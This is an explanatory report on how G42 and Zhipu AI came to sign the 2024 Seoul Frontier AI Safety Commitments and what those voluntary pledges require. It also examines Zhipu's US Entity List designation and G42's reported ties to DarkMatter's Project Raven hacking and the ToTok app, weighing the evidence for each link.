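# G42 and Zhipu AI as signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

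## What did the companies promise in Seoul, and who signed?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen companies that had agreed to them. The summit was a smaller follow-up to the first in the series, which Britain held at Bletchley Park the previous November. Leaders met virtually on the first day, and digital ministers met in Seoul on the second. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the hosts kept to the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

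Nine of the sixteen companies were American, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The other seven included G42 and Zhipu. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi with backing from Microsoft. Its chief executive had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, a surveillance firm. Zhipu, founded in 2019 and now called Z.ai, is a Beijing company that makes the GLM family of AI models. In January 2025 the United States added it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means anyone sending it items covered by US export rules needs a licence.

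Signing the commitments may lead a company, or others that follow it, to adopt safety practices they would not otherwise have adopted (norm widening). It may also, or instead, bring the company trust that its conduct has not earned (reputation laundering). How far either happened with G42 and Zhipu AI depends first on what the companies agreed to do.

### The eight paragraphs

The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes", and three definitions. The only promise with a deadline is in the preamble, where each company undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the signatories had a little under nine months.

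A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it would not accept, and what it does when a model reaches that level. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

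In the preamble, the companies also "affirm their commitment" to follow a list of current good practices, without setting a date. These include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

Paragraphs I to V make up the first outcome, which covers finding and managing risk. Under paragraph I, companies commit to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.

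Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a model's risk, unless reduced, counts as intolerable. A company may define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the context of deployment. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. In Google's framework at the time, for example, a model would reach one threshold if it could enable an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

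Under paragraph III, a company explains which measures will keep risk below its thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or tightening security around its weights. Under paragraph IV, if those measures may not be enough, the company continues developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under paragraph V, it promises to keep investing in all of this.

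The second outcome, accountability, is covered by paragraph VI alone, which commits companies to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work and to keep their internal governance under review. The third outcome, transparency, is covered by two paragraphs. Paragraph VII commits companies to report publicly on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in checking their models and their compliance. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that nobody outside takes part. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the announcement, makes the same point.

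Governments and commentators quoted Paragraph IV more than any other part of the commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. But the company that makes the promise also sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards suffice, so it could set the threshold high enough that it never has to stop anything. The Forum post raises a related worry, that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework and people might not notice.

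The same post includes a rough survey of where the signatories stood in May 2024, which its author wrote off the top of the head from public information. According to the survey, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had anything resembling thresholds, plans for mitigation, or a procedure for when risks reached a threshold, and everyone else had done nothing on any of these points. If that is right, the commitments required far more of G42 and Zhipu than of Anthropic, which had in effect signed up to its own existing policy, and the norm had the most room to widen among the newcomers.

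### What the text leaves out

The commitments set no conditions on a signatory's past conduct, ownership or customers, and they do not require a company to have any safety work in place before signing. They create no body to check compliance and no procedure for suspending or removing a company, whether for breaking its commitments or for any other reason. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

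In the Commons on 23 May 2024, the shadow minister Chris Bryant asked whether developers were "still marking their own homework", and the technology minister Saqib Bhatti agreed that "these are voluntary agreements", according to the transcript in Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). There was already reason to doubt such agreements. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four developers who had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release had not yet done so. When the magazine asked the UK technology department whether voluntary promises were enough given this, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

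A change of government brought no enforcement either. In July 2025 an MP asked what ministers were doing to make signatories honour their commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government replied that it expects them to "stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute has continuing discussions with the major developers. The summits also have no permanent staff to follow up with companies, since each host government supplies its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing secretariat whose tasks would include following up on these promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies revise such commitments unilaterally, and that when one lab weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow.

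The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The text does not specify who decides whether a model qualifies. A developer some way behind the leaders could argue that its models fall outside the definition and that most of the eight paragraphs do not yet apply to it, although the promise to publish a framework names all the signatories.

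The commitments concern severe risks but do not list any. The ministers' statement of the following day gave two examples: help for people trying to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI's potential to evade human oversight. The words "surveillance", "military" and "human rights" do not appear in the companies' text. Paragraph I says risk assessments cover "foreseeable use and misuse", which could be read to include state surveillance, but the company would still decide whether the risk was severe. The commitments also apply only to general-purpose models, which face-recognition networks and spyware are not. A firm could therefore keep all of its Seoul promises while selling surveillance tools to a government, and evidence of such sales would not show a breach.

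Three of the eight paragraphs mention a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Home governments may evaluate models (paragraph I), are among the "trusted actors" whom companies consult, "as appropriate", when setting thresholds (paragraph II), and may receive the detailed information that a company withholds from the public (paragraph VII). There is a sensible case for involving them, because a state knows things about weapons that a software company does not. But the definition makes no distinction between states, so the trusted actor is the Chinese government for Zhipu and the government of the United Arab Emirates for G42. Consulting the home government is no check on a firm if the worry is that the firm is too close to that government's security services.

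Under Paragraph II, thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government is party to. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither China nor the UAE signed the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories were ten countries and the European Union, according to a UK government release from the summit. The release also said that developers would take input on thresholds from "governments and AI Safety Institutes", but the commitments do not mention safety institutes by name.

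### How the hosts presented the signatures

The British government emphasised the signatories' geographic spread. Its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says in its opening summary that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not mitigate. Before giving the full list, it names two signatories, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it "a world first" to have so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe agreeing to the same commitments. In Abu Dhabi's own press, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) placed G42 and the Institute beside the large American companies.

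Zhipu came up by name in Parliament two days later, when Mark Logan, a Conservative MP, asked how important it was to keep China "in the tent". Bhatti replied that it was "really important for China to be in the room", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). He then overstated the commitments, telling MPs that companies had agreed in writing not to develop or deploy models "that test the thresholds", and that the thresholds would emerge at the summit in France. Under the actual text, a company may go ahead with a risky model if its safeguards bring the risk back down, and it sets its own thresholds.

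The press release includes statements from both firms. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, wrote that artificial general intelligence brings "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and that developers must prioritise measures that align AI systems with human values. He did not mention thresholds, a safety framework or the commitments themselves. Alignment, his main subject, is absent from the commitments, one of the omissions that the Forum post describes as regrettable. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, stayed closer to the commitments, saying that G42 was "proud to join this coalition of companies" and was committing to "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Neither man said when his company would publish anything. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, while Zhipu had published none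 by late 2025.

Some outside experts in the same release were more guarded than the politicians. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who chaired the summit's scientific report, welcomed the promises but wrote that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who directs the Center for Long-term AI, wanted people to support action on the promises as well as welcome them in principle.

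### The list, and how companies got on it

Four more companies joined before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the text, records only that "additional organisations" were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the change the same day and named the companies as Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA.

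| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

The additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. They came a few weeks after the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, and Zhipu remained a signatory. Because the commitments include no procedure for removing a company, this is weak evidence of what the British and Korean governments thought of the American decision.

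There appears to be no published record of what criteria were used to choose the original sixteen signatories, who approached whom, or which companies declined. The closest thing to a stated criterion is a line in the May 2024 press release that the signatories "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That is hard to treat as a criterion, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are not among them.

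Attendance at the summit does not explain who signed either. The official roll of participants, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes G42 but neither Zhipu nor Inflection AI, both of which signed. Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom attended but did not sign. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by "self-selected participants", which is consistent with the lack of an entry test. But the press release says the two governments "secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests the hosts asked at least some of them to sign. The 2025 additions are no better documented, and the UK technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked for comment.

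## Why did the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, and what does listing forbid?

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List. It said their AI research advances China's military modernisation, but published no evidence for this. The listing restricts what suppliers may send Zhipu but leaves most other dealings legal, including signing the same declaration as the company.

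### How a company gets on the list

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules through which the Commerce Department controls exports of most commercial goods, software and technology. A committee decides who goes on it. According to the rule that added Zhipu, published in the Federal Register (2025), the committee consists of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

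To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

Foreign policy interests are also broad. The same rule removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list to support energy cooperation with India. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary responsible, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). A listing is therefore a policy decision and does not establish that a company broke any law.

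The department added Zhipu without giving notice or inviting comment, as US law allows. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with a grace period until 18 February for shipments already on their way.

For American suppliers, the listing comes close to a ban. The licence requirement covers every item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, and applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Exporters can no longer use most licence exceptions, which let them ship certain items without applying. The committee also set a "presumption of denial", which means that officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

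Some listings carry a label, "footnote 4", that extends the licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States. A separate rule in the same day's Federal Register added sixteen companies under this label, including several that belong to the chip designer Sophgo. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a commentary on the listing, reports that Zhipu received the label too, but none of the ten Zhipu entries has it.

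### The stated grounds

The January rule added eleven Chinese companies to the list, ten of which were Zhipu and its subsidiaries in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The committee gave one sentence of grounds for all ten, saying that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

That sentence does not identify any military customer, contract, product or research project. It could mean that Zhipu builds systems for the Chinese army, or only that the army stands to benefit from strong Chinese AI research, whoever does it. The second reading would apply to almost any leading Chinese developer. The committee must have had some facts to meet the legal standard, but it does not have to publish them.

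The committee was slightly more specific about the eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics. It said the company was helping to develop lithography technology, which is used to print circuits on chips, for advanced Chinese factories whose output would have military uses. It published no evidence for this either.

Press accounts have tended to add to the published grounds. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that US officials alleged Zhipu "was working with China's military", which is more than the committee alleged. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) links the decision to Zhipu's "closeness to the Chinese government", which the published grounds do not mention.

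Another reading is that Washington wanted to slow down a competitor. TechCentral described the listing as one of several last-minute measures by the outgoing administration and noted that it coincided with new rules to keep advanced chips out of China. Zhipu was then among a handful of start-ups considered frontrunners to produce a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. According to The Wire China, it was the first Chinese AI "unicorn" (a start-up worth over a billion dollars) to be listed. The timing fits this reading, but this motive is also an inference.

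The allegation may still be true, and governments often have good reason to keep intelligence secret. But an outsider can conclude only that most of the departments on the committee thought there was a case against Zhipu, and cannot judge how strong it was.

### What a listing does not forbid

The Entity List restricts what people supply to a company. It is narrower than the Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes a company's assets and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with it. Americans may still talk to Zhipu, meet with it or buy its services, provided they do not supply it with items that need a licence. Signing a joint declaration does not involve supplying any items, so Zhipu's listing gave the American signatories of the Seoul commitments no legal reason to withdraw.

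The restriction also doesn't cover downloading Zhipu's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run, because the software travels from Zhipu to the user. Zhang (2025), in an article on Zhipu's response to the listing, reported that by January 2025 the company had released more than 50 open models, with over 30 million downloads worldwide. Material a company publishes openly is generally exempt from the export rules too, so an American lab can post its safety research online even though Zhipu's staff will read it.

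A listing also does not cut a company off from Western lawyers or investors. Linklaters (2026) acted as Zhipu's Hong Kong and US counsel when Zhipu went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Zhipu excluded US persons from that share offer, but its notice, issued under its English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, cited US securities law and a separate rule on outbound investment. In a later sale in July 2026, the company offered shares to large institutional buyers in the United States.

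Legal advice differs on when a conversation counts as an export. "Technology" in the regulations includes technical know-how, which people can pass on in an email or a meeting. After the United States listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, the engineering association IEEE concluded that it had to stop Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Companies were also unsure whether they could discuss technical standards in meetings that Huawei attended, and in 2020 the department issued a special authorisation to settle the matter.

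The Seoul signatories could face a similar problem. The preamble of the commitments includes a practice to "work toward information sharing". An American company can discuss published research with Zhipu or describe its safety framework in general terms. But if it gave Zhipu an unpublished method for testing whether a model helps with weapons, or the design of the security around its model weights, it might be exporting technology to a listed company. Some lawyers would look closely at what their client planned to share, while more cautious ones would advise against the exchange altogether. MLex expected the listing to affect international cooperation, and such caution seems the most likely way for it to do so even where cooperation is legal.

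### Zhipu's links to the Chinese state

Zhipu's best-documented link to the state is its origin at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. The company says its business grew out of research there. Many technology companies begin at public universities, and this origin is not evidence of military work.

Zhipu has both private and state investors. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest private technology companies, are among its backers. Before the flotation, a group of founders, senior figures and associated partnerships held about a third of the shares. In March 2025, two months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai also put money into it. Chinese cities commonly make such investments to attract industry. A stake gives a city an interest in Zhipu's success, but it does not show that officials direct the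 company's research.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrates Zhipu's flotation as a milestone that puts the capital at the front of the global AI race. This is good evidence that officials favour the company, but not that they control it.

Zhipu also has government customers. As an example of its public-sector work, it cites a model that monitors passenger numbers on city buses and predicts when the buses will arrive. It may also do more sensitive work that it does not advertise. Nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue came from models installed on customers' own systems, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Outsiders have little chance of seeing how customers use those models.

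In June 2025 OpenAI, a competitor, wrote that Zhipu was selling AI systems to foreign governments and state-owned companies to establish Chinese technology and standards in emerging markets before American or European rivals could. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, since it had begun offering its own services to governments the month before.

Zhipu's 2025 results nonetheless support part of OpenAI's claim. In them, the company told shareholders that it was exporting "national-level large model infrastructure" under a "sovereign AI" model, meaning roughly that a country runs its own AI system. It did not name the countries. The sums were small when OpenAI was writing. Installing models for customers in Malaysia and Singapore brought in about 18 million yuan in the first half of 2025, less than a tenth of Zhipu's revenue, and some of those customers may have been private companies.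 OpenAI inferred the strategic aim, and even if it is right, selling to foreign governments is different from helping the Chinese army.

The public record documents a company with ties to a state university, some city governments among its shareholders and some public bodies among its customers. The same could be true of many Chinese technology companies. The only basis in that record for a military link is one sentence from the committee.

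### Zhipu's reply, and what has happened since

Zhipu responded on the day of the announcement. In a statement that Geopolitechs published in full, the company strongly opposed the decision and said it "lacks factual basis". Zhipu did not mention the military, so its denial was as general as the accusation. It also promised to keep to "the highest safety standards" without mentioning the Seoul commitments, although their deadline for publishing a safety framework was less than four weeks away.

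In the statement, Zhipu mainly argued that the listing would "not materially affect our business" because it had developed its own core technology. Revenue has since borne this out. It rose by 132 per cent in 2025, to 724 million yuan, and then nearly fivefold year on year in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*. Losses also grew, by about 60 per cent in 2025, mainly because Zhipu spends several times its revenue on research.

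It is harder to tell whether Zhipu would have grown faster without the listing. The company has reported a shortage of computing power since February 2026. In August, TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Zhipu was adding more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips. But earlier American controls already kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, so Zhipu would probably have had to rely on domestic chips anyway. The listing may have made little difference because Zhipu had already lost access to the American products it most wanted.

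Zhipu appears to still be on the list as of December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations* records the January 2025 rule as in force, and there is no sign of a later rule removing the company. OpenSanctions' *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* shows that it is also on Taiwan's export-control list. Taiwan's listing only weakly supports the American allegation, since Taiwan may have followed the United States.

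In July 2026 Zhipu changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. and kept its Chinese name (IT之家, *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd*, 2026). The Entity List entry uses the older names, but the licence requirement still applies because it is the same company.

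## What are G42's reported ties to DarkMatter and to state surveillance?

The United States appears never to have put G42 on the Entity List, although in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee asked for this to be considered. Even so, far more is public about G42's background than about Zhipu's alleged military work. Most of this information concerns DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance firm whose staff reportedly broke into activists' phones for the UAE government. The evidence of hacking is strong and includes admissions by three former managers, but the evidence connecting it to G42 is weaker. The best-documented link is Peng Xiao, who ran a DarkMatter subsidiary before he became G42's chief executive.

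### What DarkMatter did

The hacking operation, Project Raven, began under CyberPoint, a cybersecurity firm in Maryland. The UAE hired CyberPoint around 2009 to build a surveillance programme, and the company recruited staff from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies. Its US licences allowed it to help the UAE defend its networks, but not to hack anyone. This account comes from Judge Karin Immergut's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), a US court ruling in a lawsuit against DarkMatter. The judge had to take the plaintiff's claims as true at that stage of the case, so the ruling does not prove them.

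According to the same ruling, the UAE moved Project Raven from CyberPoint to DarkMatter between December 2015 and February 2016. As an Emirati company, DarkMatter was not directly subject to the American rules that had bound CyberPoint. Those who moved included Ryan Adams, Daniel Gericke and Marc Baier, who had led the project at CyberPoint. They were formally on loan to a UAE government unit called Cyber Intelligence Operations, but they kept DarkMatter email addresses and benefits and stayed in the same building as other DarkMatter employees, which would have made it hard for an outsider to distinguish the company from the state.

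The project's best-known tool, Karma, broke into iPhones through a flaw in Apple's iMessage app. It was "zero-click", meaning the phone's owner did not have to tap a link or install anything. An operator could then copy the phone's data, read private messages and follow the owner's movements. The plaintiff alleges that Baier bought two zero-click methods of attack from American companies for DarkMatter. He bought the second in October 2016, a month after an Apple update had made the first less effective.

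A 2019 Reuters investigation found that Project Raven, a secret DarkMatter unit, was hiring former US intelligence officers to help the UAE spy on activists, diplomats and foreign leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Former US intelligence operatives charged with helping UAE hack rivals, Americans*. Former employees, including former NSA analyst Lori Stroud, told Reuters that the unit had also spied on American citizens and companies. Others said they had thought the work was legal because their superiors promised them that the US government had approved it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

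In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement with Baier, Adams and Gericke. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but do not take them to trial if the defendants comply. The three men agreed to pay $1,685,000 to resolve an investigation into breaches of export control and computer fraud laws, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel*. They also agreed to cooperate with the FBI, accept limits on their future work and never hold a US security clearance again.

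The agreement is the strongest evidence about Project Raven, because the three men accepted a written statement of facts and agreed that they had knowingly conspired to break American hacking law. But only they made this admission, there was no trial, and DarkMatter was not a party to the agreement. Mark Lesko, then acting head of the department's national security division, described the company's role, speaking of a commercial company "creating, supporting and operating systems" that let others access data without authorisation.

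The lawsuit concerns one alleged target, Loujain Alhathloul, who campaigned against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving. She alleges that DarkMatter gave her the code name "Purple Sword" and took data from her iPhone in late 2017, including while she was in the United States to speak at a conference. The UAE arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia. She says interrogators there tortured her and brought up details of her private communications. In July 2025 Immergut let her hacking claims go ahead but dismissed her separate persecution claim, and the court unsealed the opinion in August. EFF, a digital rights group that represents Alhathloul, called the lawsuit the first human rights case of its kind to get so far under the hacking law.

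DarkMatter denies hacking Alhathloul. In its answer to the court, DarkMatter Group (2025) admitted that the three men became its employees and that Baier held supervisory posts there until about November 2019. But it denied the paragraph of the complaint that describes Project Raven's move to DarkMatter, and on the 2021 agreement it only referred the court to the document. This position is awkward because its own former managers have admitted to a hacking conspiracy that covered their time at the company. The defendants also asked for permission to appeal early in *Defendants' Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal and Stay Pending Appeal* (2025). No court appears to have decided yet whether the hacking took place.

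### How strong are the links to G42?

Neither the 2021 charges nor Alhathloul's lawsuit is against G42 or Xiao. The evidence linking G42 to DarkMatter comes from other sources of varying quality, so the table grades each link by its best evidence. "Corporate record" means company registries or the firm's own statements. "Named reporting" means reporting by an identified news organisation, which may rely on unnamed officials. An "official allegation" is a claim by a government or legislature that has not published its proof, and an "inference" is a conclusion someone has drawn from the other three kinds of evidence.

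| Reported link | Best evidence | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao ran Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, from 2015 | Named reporting | 2023 |
| Xiao is executive director of Pegasus's Chinese company | Corporate record | 2023 |
| A manager holds posts in both firms' Chinese companies | Corporate record | 2023 |
| A Pegasus employee became technology chief of a G42 company | Named reporting | 2023 |
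| The UAE government spied through the ToTok app | Named reporting, citing unnamed US officials | 2019 |
| G42 and Xiao helped to create ToTok | Named reporting | 2023 |
| The UAE's national security adviser chairs and controls G42 | Named reporting, undisputed | 2023 |
| DarkMatter is a "corporate affiliate" of G42 | Official allegation | January 2024 |
| G42 took over DarkMatter's surveillance work | Inference | – |

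All the evidence in the table was public before G42 signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so the British and Korean governments could have read it before they announced the signatories.

### Peng Xiao and Pegasus

Xiao studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia. In 2015 he became chief executive of Pegasus, according to a late 2023 investigation by The Wire China. This Pegasus is unrelated to the spyware of the same name that the Israeli company NSO Group sells. CTech's *Emirati Spying App Is Linked to Company Employing Former NSO Programmers* reports that DarkMatter employed former NSO staff, which makes the two easier to confuse.

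At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Xiao said of his move to the UAE that he had been "answering a call to action from this nation", and he confirmed that he had given up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. Gordon (2023) reported the remarks in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*. Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao. The contents of the CIA report are not public.

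No public evidence shows that Xiao worked on Project Raven. He ran one part of DarkMatter's business during years when, as the three managers admitted, people at DarkMatter were conspiring to hack. He may have known about it, but his job title alone doesn't prove that, because a secret unit might well have kept its work from the head of a sister company.

Pegasus's own business appears, from outside, to have been closer to ordinary police technology. In 2017 it agreed with Huawei to develop products for "smart cities" and public safety. It had opened a Chinese subsidiary in 2015, but The Wire China could not establish what that company did.

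Corporate records show some overlap in staff between Pegasus and G42 after Xiao changed jobs. Li Xiaoxu, the general manager of a G42 company in Beijing, is also the supervisor of Pegasus's Chinese subsidiary. Zhou Xiaodong, who had worked at both MicroStrategy and Pegasus, became chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data analysis arm. The overlap is modest, at three people including Xiao, and executives often take trusted colleagues with them to a new job. None of the three has a reported role in Project Raven, and there appears to be no published record of DarkMatter or Pegasus transferring software, contracts or other assets to G42.

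Presight is better evidence of G42's involvement in state surveillance, and this evidence does not depend on a link to DarkMatter. The company has had contracts with the UAE government, the police in the Maldives and the capital of Kazakhstan. In a video from a police conference in 2023, Zhou said that "law enforcement is our main pillar". At the same event, Presight showed a police robot dog and a system for processing the contents of seized or collected devices such as phones and laptops. Police forces in democracies buy similar products. How much harm these products do depends on whom the police investigate and whether a court can stop them, and G42's public statements do not address either.

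Xiao acknowledged part of this problem at the Abu Dhabi conference, where he said that G42 keeps its partners' data safe, but that once data or models reach a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Six months later, G42 promised in Seoul to assess the "foreseeable use and misuse" of its frontier models.

### ToTok

ToTok was a messaging app that appeared in 2019 in the UAE, which restricts calls on services such as WhatsApp and Skype. Millions of people downloaded it across the Middle East, Europe, Asia, Africa and North America. In December 2019, *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*, a New York Times article, alleged that the UAE government used the app to try to track users' conversations, movements, relationships and appointments. The reporters relied on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment, and on their own investigation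 of the app and its developers.

Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores. An Apple spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company was still "investigating", so the removal does not independently confirm the spying. The Fortune article also repeated the newspaper's claim that the FBI was investigating DarkMatter for possible cybercrimes.

The reporters linked ToTok to DarkMatter through the app's publisher, Breej Holding. They concluded from a technical analysis and interviews with security experts that Breej was "most likely" a front company, according to the text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2019). They believed it was affiliated with DarkMatter. They also linked the app to Pax AI, a data-mining firm with offices in the same Abu Dhabi building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. The shared address suggests a tie to the agency but doesn't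 establish one, since many unrelated organisations share large office buildings.

Separately, The Wire China reported that Xiao and G42 were involved in creating ToTok, and that a Chinese company, Beijing Yeecall, supplied some of the app's technology. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) named G42 as the developer. If that is correct, G42 built an app that American officials believed to be a tool for mass surveillance, but it would still be unclear whether G42 designed ToTok for spying, handed over users' data, or built an app that Emirati intelligence then exploited. Of all the reported links, this one bears most directly on G42's own conduct, because it concerns a product rather than someone's past employment.

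### Sheikh Tahnoon and the ownership of G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, founded G42 in 2018 and is its chairman and controlling shareholder. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake have also invested in the company. Whale Hunting's *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon* calls him Abu Dhabi's "spymaster" and says G42 is one of four conglomerates he oversees.

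Nobody seriously disputes that Tahnoon holds both roles. They give him the authority to ask G42 for help with intelligence work and would make it difficult for G42 to refuse, but they are not evidence that he has asked. In 2023, Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto who has studied G42 closely, told The Wire China that any partnership giving G42 capabilities or data "deserves scrutiny" and asked whether such capabilities also served intelligence purposes.

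Tahnoon's position also weakens one of the few outside checks in the Seoul commitments, the role they give to a company's home government. He chairs G42 and is also the senior official responsible for any national security question it takes to the UAE government.

### The letter of January 2024

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the US commerce secretary asking the department to examine whether G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He wanted an explanation by 2 February for any that it decided to leave off.

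Most of the letter is about China. Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He named Huawei and the genetics company BGI as partners, and warned that American technology sold to G42 could end up with its Chinese affiliates. He also raised concerns about research ties between Chinese universities under US export controls and an Abu Dhabi university where Xiao held a leadership position.

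The surveillance allegations take up one paragraph of Gallagher's letter. He wrote that DarkMatter was a "corporate affiliate" of G42 and that it developed spyware that could be used against dissidents, journalists, politicians and American companies. He noted Xiao's leadership positions at Pegasus, and complained that the Commerce Department had placed no restrictions on either DarkMatter or G42. He cited documents the committee had reviewed but did not publish them. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), does not mention DarkMatter.

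Five of the thirteen affiliates have DarkMatter in their names, and AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024) treated them as connected to the Emirati firm. But the committee may have confused that firm with a Chinese start-up called Dark Matter AI, or Dmai. All five affiliates are in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the first is "DarkMatter AI Technology (Guangzhou)". Dmai's backers include funds controlled by the Guangzhou government, according to AVCJ, a trade publication on private equity.

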